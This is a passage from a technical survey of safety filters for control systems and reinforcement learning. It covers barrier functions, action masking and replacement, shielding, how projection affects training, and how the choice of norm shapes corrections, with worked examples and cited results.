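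Ames and colleagues describe a way to build a valid barrier from a fallback policy. For each state, let h be the smallest safety margin that would occur if the fallback took over now and kept control. For the car, the fallback is full braking and the margin is the distance to the wall. That distance is smallest when the car has stopped, so

h = d − v²/16.

This h is zero or more exactly when the car can still stop. Acceleration appears in its first derivative, dh/dt = −v(1 + a/8), so no second condition is needed. Full braking, a = −8, makes dh/dt zero, which satisfies the barrier condition for every α. A high α therefore no longer causes a crash, at least if the filter acts continuously. With α = 1, the filter starts correcting a coasting driver at about 35 metres from the wall, and with α = 10 at just under 20 metres. Raising α further brings this filter arbitrarily close to the one that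 intervenes only at the last safe moment.

The car is simple enough for a formula. For other machines, the filter has to simulate the fallback and work out how the result changes with each state variable, which takes a lot of computation when there are many variables. The resulting set contains only states from which that fallback succeeds. Another method searches for h among polynomials, proving that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. Researchers have also trained neural networks to represent h.

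Wabersich and colleagues call finding valid barriers an open research question, especially when actions have limits. *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) describes finding a single barrier for a robot among irregular obstacles as a known challenge.

### Filters that act in steps

In practice, a filter computes an action and holds it until the next update, so the condition dh/dt ≥ −αh is guaranteed only at the start of each step. Suppose the robot on the track has α = 3 and updates every half second. At 0.9 metres from the wall, its speed limit is 2.7 metres per second, so the filter leaves the proposed 2 metres per second unchanged. At that speed, the robot would cover a metre before the next update, so it hits the wall.

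Very short steps usually make the error small, but not always. In *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...*, Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied states in which the action has no immediate effect on h. The quadratic program then accepts any action, so the filter briefly has no effect. In their simulation, a system based on data from a real quadrotor left the safe set in this way even though the filter updated every millisecond. One of their remedies is to pull the executed action towards a fallback policy near such states, so the filter no longer executes the permitted action closest to the proposal.

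A *discrete-time* barrier condition deals with the steps directly. It compares h at the end of a step with h at the beginning:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now), with γ greater than 0 and at most 1.

With γ = 0.2, the system may use up at most a fifth of its remaining margin in one step. With γ = 1, the condition only requires h(next) ≥ 0, which means staying in the safe set.

The coasting car from the earlier example is 20 metres from the wall and moving at 17 metres per second, with half-second steps. If h = 16d − v² (the car's barrier multiplied by 16), then h is 31. With γ = 1, the gentlest permitted braking is 6 metres per second squared, which is the nearest safe action. With γ = 0.5 it is about 7. As γ approaches zero it approaches 8, which is full braking and exactly what the fallback would do. The state, the driver's proposal and the measure of distance are the same in every case, so changing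 γ alone can move the "smallest" correction from the gentlest safe braking to the hardest the car can manage.

The discrete condition is harder to compute with because h of the next state usually doesn't depend linearly on the action, even if the next state does. The filter then has to solve a nonlinear problem instead of a quadratic program. Brunke and colleagues note that many engineers therefore keep using the continuous condition and accept that its guarantee is only approximate.

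### Tunable and explicit filters

In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) avoid both the search for a barrier and the nonlinear problem for linear systems with convex constraints. They start from any convex set that contains the origin and in which the system can be kept. They calculate h for a given state by scaling the set until its edge passes through that state, then subtracting the scaling factor from 1. So h is 1 at the origin, 0.5 halfway to the edge and 0 on the edge. They prove that h is a valid barrier, and the filter remains a quadratic program.

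Researchers at Bosch tested the filter on an electric motor that needs a new command every 150 microseconds. The filter's calculation took at most 28 microseconds. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.2 made the filter intervene earlier and more smoothly. The researchers present γ as a setting for engineers to adjust when they install the machine, so how much the filter changes a command depends partly on how smoothly those engineers want it to intervene.

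Other recent work removes the numerical solver. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, point out that a solver in an aircraft's control loop must be certified for every flight condition and may fail to finish in time. They derive an exact formula for each combination of constraints that can bind. At each step, their filter first checks whether the previous combination still applies. In a simulated aircraft, it had to look for a new one only 8 times in 3,000 steps.

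A filter cannot work as designed if its constraints contradict each other or require more than the machine can do. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check for this in advance in linear systems with linear limits, and how to tell whether changing the gains would help. In one example, a system with a maximum acceleration of 2 could reach a permitted state where a constraint required 2.6. Halving α₁ for the two limits on position removed such states, after which any final gain of at least 7/19 worked for all five limits. Raising the final gain never creates a conflict in a permitted state, because it only loosens the constraint there. The earlier gain, α₁, can create conflicts because it determines how fast the system may be moving at a given distance from the limit. Some conflicts remain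 at any final gain, and then the designer has to change the barrier or the limits.

Mousavi and colleagues' aircraft example has limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load, and two controls, the ailerons and the rudder. In simulation, the filter kept all three quantities within their limits by clipping two numbers at each step. To make the clipping exact, they measured distance from the pilot's command by changes in the rudder and in the mixture of aileron and rudder that rolls the aircraft, instead of by changes in each control separately. The action nearest to the pilot's command by this measure is generally not the nearest by ordinary distance.

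## Masking and replacement: removing unsafe actions or swapping them out

*Action masking* removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. *Action replacement* swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe action that need not resemble it. Neither needs a distance between actions, unlike projection and barrier filters, which look for a safe action near the proposed one. Both therefore also work when the actions are discrete, such as button presses on a game controller.

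### Masking a menu of actions

Take the car 20 metres from the wall at 17 metres per second, and suppose its policy picks at random from four actions. It coasts with probability 0.5, brakes at 3 metres per second squared with probability 0.3, at 6 with probability 0.15 and at 8 with probability 0.05. Only the last two are safe. A mask sets the other probabilities to zero and divides the remaining two by their sum, 0.2. The car then brakes at 6 with probability 0.75 and at 8 with probability 0.25. In general, if π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, the masked policy is

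π_m(a|s) = π(a|s) / (total probability of the safe actions in s) if a is safe, and 0 if it is not.

Masking keeps the safe actions in proportion, so braking at 6 remains three times as likely as braking at 8. Redrawing until a safe action comes up gives the same probabilities, which are, in one precise sense, the closest to the original that exclude every unsafe action. Projection instead turns both coasting and braking at 3 into braking at 6, so the car brakes fully 5 per cent of the time, as in the original policy, compared with 25 per cent under the mask.

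A masking filter has to check every action before the policy chooses, so the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of actions. A filter that acts after the policy chooses can start by checking only the proposed action. If the checking procedure can verify only a few actions as safe, a masked policy has few options, and if it can verify none, the formula that rescales the remaining probabilities divides by zero. Masking also requires access to the policy's probabilities, which engineers have for a neural network but not for a human driver.

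Masking became common through game-playing programs, including those that learned StarCraft II and Dota 2, though their developers described it in only a few sentences. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) worked out why masking is compatible with policy-gradient learning, which adjusts a network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The network gives each action a score, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities. The mask replaces the score of each forbidden action with a very large negative number, such as minus 100 million, which makes its probability practically zero.

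In their example, four actions have equal scores, and the policy picks the first and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, learning changes the four scores by 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25 (times a step size). If a mask forbids the third action, the changes are 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the forbidden action's score stays the same. In general, the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant in any given state. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is differentiable too, and the usual policy gradient theorem applies to it.

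Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game. On the largest map, of 24 by 24 squares, there were about three billion possible actions, so the network chose each action's eight components separately. The mask covered two of these components, the unit to command and the unit to attack. Masked agents solved the task on all four map sizes. Agents that instead received penalties for invalid actions solved it only on the smallest map. On the other maps they scored at most 1, while masked agents scored 40.

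An invalid command in this game only wastes a turn, so the experiment is more about efficient learning than safety. One result still matters for safety, because it shows that an agent trained with a mask may continue to depend on it. When the researchers removed the mask after training, the score on the two largest maps fell from 40 to about 17, and the agents tried to command a nonexistent unit at least 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps.

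### Masking continuous actions

A steering angle has infinitely many values, so no filter can check them one by one. Krasowski and colleagues proposed rescaling instead. If the full range of an action runs from L to H and the safe range from l to h, the filter executes

â = l + (a − L)(h − l)/(H − L).

Suppose a car on a narrow bridge can steer up to 30 degrees either way, but only angles up to 10 degrees are safe. Rescaling divides every angle by three. A proposal of 30 degrees becomes 10, and one of 15 becomes 5, although projection would have allowed 10. A proposal of 9 degrees, which was already safe, becomes 3. Unlike projection, which never changes a safe action, rescaling changes nearly all of them whenever the safe range is smaller than the full range.

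Rescaling does little harm to a policy that trains with the mask, because the policy can learn to output 27 degrees to get 9. For a human driver, though, the steering wheel would respond differently on every stretch of road. Rescaling is therefore not a minimal intervention in either of the usual senses, because it acts often and its changes aren't small.

With several actions, the method of Krasowski and colleagues needs a safe set that is a box with the same centre as the full range. Such a box can be a poor fit when the actions interact. In a simple drone, for example, the sum of the two thrusts lifts it and their difference turns it. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) introduced three masks for more general convex sets.

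The *ray mask* scales the policy's action along the line from the centre of the safe set through that action. If the edge of the safe set lies 40 per cent of the way from the centre to the edge of the full action space along this line, the mask multiplies the action's distance from the centre by 0.4. The *generator mask* requires the safe set to be a zonotope, which is the set of all points reachable from a centre by adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. The policy chooses these multipliers instead of an action, and every choice gives a safe action.

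The *distributional mask* is the true counterpart of masking a finite list of actions. It sets the probability density outside the safe set to zero and preserves the relative densities inside, so it doesn't move actions that are already safe. But it has to draw each action by a random walk through the safe set. With six-dimensional actions, computation was about 170 times slower than with no mask, compared with 2.7 times slower for the ray mask and 1.6 for the generator mask.

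Stolz and colleagues tested the masks on four simulated tasks, training ten agents per method with PPO, a common algorithm. In the first task, the agent had to get round an obstacle to reach a goal. In the next two, it had to stabilise a drone in two and three dimensions. In the fourth, it controlled a two-legged walker, and the mask enforced a fixed limit on the combined power of the walker's six motors, regardless of state. The table gives the average return after training, where higher is better. "Replacement" means swapping an action outside the permitted set for a random one inside it.

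| Method | Obstacle | 2D drone | 3D drone | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | −71 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Replacement | −60 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 19 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −14 | −0.23 | −0.66 | too slow to test |

The masks clearly outperformed replacement on the obstacle and walker tasks, and did about the same on both drone tasks. Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking has the advantage when safe actions fill a fairly large part of the action space. Safe actions filled 70 per cent of it on average in the obstacle task, compared with 28 and 25 per cent in the drone tasks. The walker doesn't fit that pattern, since masking did better there even though only about 8 per cent of the actions respected the power limit.

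None of these masks can handle a set of safe actions that is split into separate pieces, such as the headings to the left and right of a pillar. To handle such sets, Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024), in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, train one network to generate safe actions from all parts of the set and a second to choose among them. A small change in the second network's output can then move the action from one side of an obstacle to the other. The first network occasionally generates an unsafe action, so the method does not guarantee safety on its own.

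### Replacing an unsafe action

Like projection, replacement leaves safe proposals unchanged. When a proposal is unsafe, the filter instead executes either a random safe action or a fallback policy's action. For the coasting driver near the wall, the filter brakes at 6 with projection, at 8 with the fallback, and at between 6 and 8 with random replacement, averaging 7.

The fallback version is the simplest to build, because the filter needs only one safe action, not the full set of them. For complex machines that must react quickly, it may be the only option. Drawing a random safe action requires the full set or a way to search it. Filters that sample candidate actions and take the closest safe one lie between replacement and projection.

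A drastic replacement can also be a deliberate choice. Krasowski and colleagues report an argument by Fisac and others that, in an uncertain world, moving as far as possible from danger performs better than projecting to the nearest safe action. The nearest safe action is typically at the edge of the safe set, where a small error in the model can make it unsafe.

### The next action on the agent's own list

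*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies both ideas to systems with a finite number of states. The shield can be placed before the agent, where it provides a list of safe actions (masking), or after the agent, where it corrects unsafe choices. It must restrict the agent as little as possible, a requirement the paper calls "minimum interference".

The shield needs a simplified model of the surroundings and a rule that separates safe from unsafe behaviour, which may cover a whole history of actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a later overview, explains how to compute a shield using the example of a delivery drone on a grid in uncertain wind. The algorithm first marks the squares where the drone would hit a building. It then marks every square from which the wind could push the drone onto a marked square no matter what the drone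 does, and repeats this step until there are no more squares to mark. The unmarked squares form the safe set.

Sometimes no action is safe against every possible wind. The shield can then allow actions whose risk is below a threshold, where the risk is calculated by assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. An agent that takes a permitted risk at every step breaks that assumption, so its total risk may be well above the threshold.

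The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues picks a correction in a third way. As Krasowski and colleagues describe it, the agent submits several actions in order of preference, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If none is safe, it executes a random safe action. If the agent ranks every possible action, the result is the same as masking an agent that always takes its highest-scoring action, but a shorter list gives the shield fewer actions to check.

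This gives "smallest change" another meaning. Suppose a driver is heading straight for a pillar and can safely steer either 10 degrees left or 15 degrees right. The driver wants to take a turn-off to the right just beyond the pillar. The nearest safe action is 10 degrees left, but the driver's second choice is 15 degrees right, because the driver's ranking reflects the goal as well as the size of the turn.

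The case for the nearest safe action assumed that the loss grows with distance from the proposal. That assumption is unnecessary if the agent accurately ranks actions by how well each would serve its goal, because the highest-ranked safe action then sacrifices the least of that goal. For such an agent, this is surely the better notion of a small change. It also works when the distance between actions can't be measured.

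However, accurate rankings are hard to get. A human driver supplies only one steering angle, not a ranked list of options. A learning agent has usually tried its lower-ranked actions less often, so its estimates of them may be poor, and the filter uses those estimates to choose a replacement. The agent may also have ranked an action highly because it planned to follow it with an unsafe one, which the filter will block. If a fault or deliberate manipulation produced the first choice, it probably influenced the second as well.

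A ranking also gives only the order of the actions, not whether the second choice is almost as good as the first or far worse. Many continuous policies spread their probability symmetrically around one preferred action, so ranking actions by probability is the same as ranking them by distance from that action.

### Which method performs best

Krasowski and colleagues compared random replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, and holding a drone steady in a vertical plane despite disturbances. They used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, and all the filters used the same safe set. No filtered agent violated safety during or after training. Without a filter, three of the five algorithms still had violation rates of 94 to 96 per cent on the drone task after training.

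Averaged over the algorithms, replacement earned the most reward on the drone task and intervened much less often than projection. The random safe action used in replacement is usually further from the proposed action than the nearest safe action, which projection uses, so these agents did worse with the smaller correction.

The researchers attribute this to projection's tendency to put the system where few safe actions remain. For example, if the car near the wall brakes at 6, it ends up on the edge of its safe set, and its only safe action at the next step is full braking at 8. If it brakes at 7 instead, it can next brake at anything from about 6.7 upwards. An agent that has just received the smallest correction is therefore likely to need another. Small numerical errors also caused trouble because they sometimes left the projection without a solution.

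The argument for small corrections also assumed that the proposed action reflects a goal. That assumption is weak for an agent in training, which proposes many actions as experiments. The benchmark is therefore of little use for judging filters for human drivers, who would be unlikely to accept a car that responded differently each time they made the same mistake.

Even for learning agents, two small tasks support only a modest conclusion. Most methods ended with nearly the same reward on the pendulum, so the finding rests mainly on the drone, where the ranking depended on the algorithm. Random replacement did better than projection with four of the five algorithms, but worse with the continuous version of PPO. With TD3, masking scored highest at −0.16, compared with −0.19 for replacement and −0.25 for projection.

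The comparison with masking has two further weaknesses. First, the masks were boxes, which suited the drone badly, and later masks for general convex sets performed about as well as replacement on similar drones. Second, the intervention rates aren't comparable, because for replacement and projection the rate is the share of steps at which the filter changed the action, while for masking it is a ratio of volumes of safe action sets.

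Results from other comparisons are mixed. Krasowski and colleagues cite a study of energy management in which a fallback did better than random replacement, and one of cruise control in which the agent learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. Theile and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm with seven joints to reach a target among as many as 20 obstacles. When their filter replaced unsafe movements with staying still, the arm never hit anything, but at first it learned almost nothing, presumably because the filter replaced most of its movements. The arm learned much faster and performed better with projection, and did better still with their own mapping method. Among the methods that avoided all collisions, mapping combined with replacement performed best, since staying still did little harm once the arm seldom proposed unsafe movements.

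## What a policy learns when its actions are corrected in training

When a policy trains with a safety filter, its rewards come from the executed actions, which often differ from the ones it proposed. This affects how well the policy learns, what it later proposes, and what happens if someone later runs it without the filter.

### A filter in the environment or in the policy

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train two networks together. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* estimates the *return*, the total future reward. The algorithm adjusts the actor in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

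An engineer can make the filter part of the environment, which leaves the algorithm unchanged. If the policy proposes coasting and the filter brakes at 6, the algorithm attributes what happens next to coasting. The engineer can instead make the filter the last layer of the policy. The critic then rates only executed actions, and the algorithm differentiates through the projection to compute how changing the proposal would change the executed action.

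In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare the two placements for convex sets of safe actions and prove that the best achievable return is the same for both. Each update is also the same with A2C, whose actor draws actions at random and whose critic rates states. The placement matters for algorithms such as TD3, whose actor outputs one definite action per state and whose critic rates that action.

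### Action aliasing

The car is 20 metres from the wall, travelling at 17 metres per second, and can safely brake at 6 to 8 metres per second squared. We assume that braking at 7 is best for the task and that the reward is minus the square of the difference between the braking rate and 7.

| Proposed braking | Executed braking | Reward | Reward minus squared correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −1 | −37 |
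| 3 | 6 | −1 | −10 |
| 5.9 | 6 | −1 | −1.01 |
| 6.5 | 6.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Coasting earns the same reward as braking at 5.9 because the filter changes both to braking at 6. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. A policy that proposes braking at 3 gets no signal to brake harder, because a slightly different proposal earns the same reward. If braking at 6 were the best safe action, aliasing would do no harm here, because every unsafe proposal would produce it.

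When an action has two components and only one limit applies, aliasing hides only part of the information. Under the constraint 3a₁ + 4a₂ ≤ 5, the proposals (1.7, 0.6), (2, 1) and (2.6, 1.8) all become (1.4, 0.2). The learner can still discover the effect of moving along the boundary, but not of moving straight towards or away from it. At a corner where two limits meet, a whole wedge of proposals leads to the same action, so a small change to a proposal inside the wedge has no effect.

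When the filter is in the environment, an accurate critic is flat in the hidden direction, but a critic is never perfectly accurate, and its errors may leave some slope for the actor to follow. When the filter is in the policy, the derivative of the projection is exactly zero in that direction. For this constraint, the derivative is a matrix with rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), which maps any step along (3, 4) to zero. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm when the filter is in the policy.

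### Penalising the correction

When the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, such as w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With w = 1, the reward now improves steadily from coasting to braking at 7, as the last column of the table shows. In principle, the penalty does not change which executed behaviour is best, because a policy can avoid the penalty by proposing the safe action that the filter would have executed.

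When the filter is part of the policy, a reward penalty cannot restore a derivative that is zero, so researchers add a term to the actor's objective. The simplest term is the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions. It pulls a proposal only to the edge of the safe action set and does not account for later corrections. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates all future penalties, which can also steer the policy away from safe actions that make another correction likely, such as braking at exactly 6.

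They tested these methods on balancing a pendulum, steadying a drone, steering a point mass around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. Each method had seven training runs per task, and they tried four values of w from 0.1 to 2. The table gives the average return (higher is better) with TD3. The remedy columns use the best setting for each task.

| Task | In environment | In environment, with penalty | In policy | In policy, with remedy |
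|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, as the theory predicts. The remedies more than made up for this on most tasks, although the last column shows the best of eight settings and the penalty column the best of only four. Training took roughly 3 to 12 times as long with the filter in the policy. With A2C and no remedy, the two placements gave identical results on every task, as the proof requires.

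The penalty had uneven effects. On the drone, w = 2 cut the average number of interventions from 194 to 46 and improved the return. In the building, w = 1 eliminated interventions but lowered the return from −16 to −23, probably because the policy kept well away from limits it should have approached. In the obstacle task, w = 2 increased interventions and lowered the return. With A2C on the pendulum, w = 0.5 raised the return from −177 to −25, while w = 2 raised it only to −156.

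A penalty of this kind makes the metric part of the training signal. The distance between actions, which would otherwise determine only what the filter executes, now also determines which mistakes the policy is trained most strongly to avoid. The weight w sets how much is subtracted from the task reward for each unit of squared correction.

### Four ways to record a corrected step

Learning algorithms store each step as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. After a correction, somebody has to decide which action goes into the record. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options. If the car proposes coasting and the filter brakes at 6, the algorithm can record:

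- the proposed action, which is coasting, with the reward that braking at 6 earned;
- the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from that reward;
- the executed action, which is braking at 6, with its reward;
- both, meaning one record of coasting with the penalty and one of braking at 6 without it.

In one drone benchmark, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, averaged over five algorithms. This held for both projection and random replacement, and the method also beat the average of the unfiltered agents. A constant penalty was enough to help in that benchmark, while Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, got their best results by penalising the squared size of the correction.

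Recording the executed action, either alone or alongside the proposed action, helped projection and hurt replacement. The benchmark's main comparison between the two recorded the proposed action without a penalty, which was the worst of the four recording methods for projection. Projection therefore did poorly in that comparison partly because of how the actions were recorded.

Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement does poorly because it often records actions the policy would almost never choose. This matters most for *on-policy* algorithms such as PPO, which assume that the recorded actions come from the current policy. They recommend recording executed actions only with *off-policy* algorithms, which can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose.

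Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derive the correct update for a stochastic policy whose actions are projected by a filter. The algorithm should evaluate the outcome of the executed action but adjust the probability of the proposed one. The executed action has no ordinary probability density to adjust, because projection maps a region of unsafe proposals onto the boundary of the safe set.

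### When projection spoils the optimum

Gros and colleagues also show how projection can make a well-trained policy worse. In *Q-learning*, an algorithm estimates the long-run cost Q of every action in a state and picks the action with the lowest Q. If that action is unsafe, projection replaces it with the nearest safe action, which may not have the lowest Q among the safe ones.

Suppose the loss is (a₁ − 2)² + 16(a₂ − 1)², which is lowest at the proposed action (2, 1), and the safety limit is again 3a₁ + 4a₂ ≤ 5. Projection gives (1.4, 0.2), with a loss of 10.6. The safe action with the lowest loss is (0.5, 0.875), with a loss of 2.5. It is further from the proposal, but it hardly changes the second component. The premise that loss grows with distance fails here because the same change from the proposal adds 16 times as much loss in the second component as in the first.

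Their remedy is to minimise Q directly over the safe actions, which makes the distance unnecessary. This also prevents errors in the estimate of Q from favouring unsafe actions. A learner that has executed only safe actions has no data on unsafe ones, so an unsafe action may have the lowest estimated Q only because the estimate is wrong.

Gros and colleagues derive the matrix that corrects the gradient for the projection when an algorithm like TD3 treats the filter as part of the policy. With one linear constraint, this is the matrix from the aliasing example. Leaving it out generally biases the updates, but including it makes the gradient zero in one direction, as in that example.

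### Learning behind an ideal filter

The loss in the Q-learning example arises because the policy chooses its proposal without accounting for the filter. A policy that learns the consequences of its proposals after filtering can propose (0.5, 0.875), which the filter leaves unchanged. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that learning behind an ideal filter does not reduce performance in the long run.

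The theorem assumes a least restrictive filter that reliably enforces the largest possible safe set. Training must start inside that set. The environment and the filter must not change over time, and rewards must be bounded. The learning algorithm must converge on ordinary problems, and the policy must run behind the same filter after training.

Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes a in state s. The best achievable return J behind the filter satisfies

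J(s) = max over all proposals a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + β × expected J(s′) ],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and β is a discount factor below 1. As a runs through all proposals, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe actions, since nothing else comes out and every safe action comes out when the policy proposes it. The equation is therefore the same as for an agent that may choose only safe actions. With β below 1 it has a single solution, so the best returns are equal. If a policy is within ε of the best return behind the filter, then the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy.

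As in the earlier result of Hsu and colleagues, the filter's choice of safe action makes no difference. The size of corrections can therefore affect only how easily a learner reaches the best return.

The experiments used a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of test tasks. The car either drove to a goal among four pillars or circled as fast as possible inside a square wall. Two filters replaced unsafe actions with actions from a learned fallback policy, so neither kept corrections small. One filter relied on a learned estimate of safety, while the other simulated the fallback for up to 100 steps to check that the car could stop. Over five random seeds, the simulating filter allowed no violations in training. The other filter allowed some, but fewer than either of two unfiltered methods. Both filtered policies matched or exceeded the final returns of the unfiltered methods,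 and on the circling task the simulating filter gave the highest return and the fastest learning.

Real filters meet the premises to very different degrees:

Almost no real filter allows every safe action. Even in these experiments, the learned estimate let violations through, and the simulating filter rejected any action from which its fallback could not stop in time. If a filter reliably enforces a smaller set, the same proof applies to that set, but the policy can never recover what the filter forbids. For example, no amount of training would speed up the robot on the track if its barrier filter had a low α.

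Starting in the safe set is easy to arrange in simulation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues draw starting states at random until their predictive filter finds a safe plan from one.

A filter's corrections depend on more than the present state if it stores which side of an obstacle it chose or falls back on its last successful plan. Engineers can fix this by including the filter's memory in the state given to the policy. If the filter updates its model during training, the assumption that the filter is fixed holds only after the updates stop.

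**An algorithm that converges.** Some algorithms, such as Q-learning with a finite table of states and actions, have been proven to converge, but these proofs don't cover most training with large neural networks. Aliasing creates flat regions where an actor can get stuck, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will get out.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend the result to two-player contests. If both players have ideal filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe strategies, so neither player can gain by switching to another safe strategy. This extension does not cover an opponent who is willing to break the safety rules. In simulated games between four-legged robots, policies that used the same learned filter in training and in play won more often than policies from eight other safe learning methods.

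### Running the policy without the filter

None of these guarantees apply to the policy alone. A policy that always proposes coasting near the wall can earn as much behind the filter as one that proposes braking at 6, but it crashes without the filter. This dependence shows in its intervention rate during training, not in its reward. The drone policy that needed 194 interventions relied largely on the filter's corrections to fly. A penalty reduces this dependence but doesn't guarantee that the policy will propose only safe actions, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note. They assume that the filter stays on after training.

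Adding a filter only after training causes problems too. A policy trained without the filter may keep pushing against a limit while the filter keeps stopping it, which makes the motion jerky. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues saw this on a real miniature drone, which followed its path poorly under such a policy and more smoothly and accurately under one trained with the filter.

Training behind a filter can also undermine the premise that a proposal reflects the decision-maker's goal. If a policy has learned without a penalty, its proposal (2, 1) may mean only that the policy does well when the filter replaces that action with (1.4, 0.2). A filter that measures distance differently could change the same proposal to (2, −0.25), an action the policy may never have tried.

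## How the choice of norm changes the correction

A policy trained behind one filter may perform worse behind another that measures distance differently, but the system stays just as safe. The induction proof that the system stays inside the safe set requires only that every executed action be safe, however the filter chose it. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, use this fact to let the measure of distance vary from state to state and to learn it from data. *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) also allows a family of distances, all with the same guarantee as long as the constraints never conflict.

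The exception is a filter with a slack variable, which weighs the size of the correction against the size of the violation. For the car near the wall, a penalty of 0.75 was enough to make the filter brake as hard as safety required. If acceleration were measured in centimetres per second squared instead of metres per second squared, the squared correction would be 10,000 times as large, so the penalty would have to rise to 7,500 to have the same effect.

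### One constraint, four nearest actions

A *norm* is a rule that gives the length of a vector, and the distance between two actions is the length of their difference. Suppose a car is drifting towards a parked lorry and its driver proposes neither to steer nor to brake. Let u₁ be the steering away from the lorry and u₂ the braking, each as a fraction of its maximum. The proposal is (0, 0), and safety requires

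u₁ + 2u₂ ≥ 1,

so a unit of braking helps twice as much as a unit of steering. The table gives the size of four safe corrections under four norms. The weighted norm in the last column is √(u₁² + 16u₂²), which makes squared braking sixteen times as costly as squared steering.

| Steering, braking | Sum of changes (L1) | Euclidean (L2) | Largest change (L∞) | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
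| (0.2, 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.61 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 1.37 |
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Each correction is the smallest possible under one of the norms. The driver gets half braking and no steering under L1, and hard steering with light braking under the weighted norm.

The L1 norm puts the whole correction into the input that has the most effect per unit. When that input is braking, the driver keeps control of the steering, which is easy to understand and may be what the driver wants. But the correction can jump from one input to the other. If the effect of steering rises from 1.9 to 2.1 as the car moves, while the effect of braking stays at 2, the filter switches from half braking and no steering to 48 per cent steering and no braking. When the two effects are equal, every way of dividing the correction between them is equally close to the driver's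 original input.

Under the L∞ norm, the filter changes both inputs by the same amount, which keeps the largest single change as small as possible. This norm, too, can give more than one nearest action. For example, if the filter also controlled the indicator lights, which don't affect this constraint, it could change their setting by up to a third without increasing the distance. A weighted Euclidean norm always gives a single nearest action when the constraints are linear and some safe action exists. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) relies on this for a filter with separate weights and limits for each input.

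Convenience can also determine the choice of norm. *Safety Filter for Robust Disturbance Rejection via Online Optimization* (Lai and Seiler, 2025) presents a filter for precision tasks such as pointing a satellite. In its example, a learning controller estimated a vibration and cancelled it, which cut the standard deviation of the output from 0.27 to 0.06. With a small error in the model of the machine, the same controller made the system unstable. The filter prevents this while minimising the largest change to the controller's command. Lai and Seiler chose the L∞ norm partly because the filter can then enforce stability by simply limiting the command.

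The norm matters less when the car's physical limits leave few possible corrections. If the brakes could deliver only 0.3, then L1, L2 and L∞ would all give (0.4, 0.3). The norm matters more when the model is wrong, because it determines which modelling errors the car is exposed to, although it has no effect on the guarantee itself. All four corrections in the table meet the constraint with no margin. If steering on a wet road is only 90 per cent as effective as the model predicts, braking alone still reaches the required total of 1, but the correction that relies mainly on steering reaches only 0.92.

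### Weights and units

The weighted correction follows from the ordinary projection by a change of scale. Let the vector p list how much each input helps, here (1, 2), and let s be the shortfall, here 1. With a weight wᵢ on each squared change, define zᵢ = √wᵢ uᵢ. The weighted distance in u is the ordinary distance in z, and the constraint becomes

(p₁/√w₁) z₁ + (p₂/√w₂) z₂ ≥ s.

Ordinary projection gives the nearest z, and dividing each zᵢ by √wᵢ gives the correction

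uᵢ = s (pᵢ/wᵢ) / (p₁²/w₁ + p₂²/w₂).

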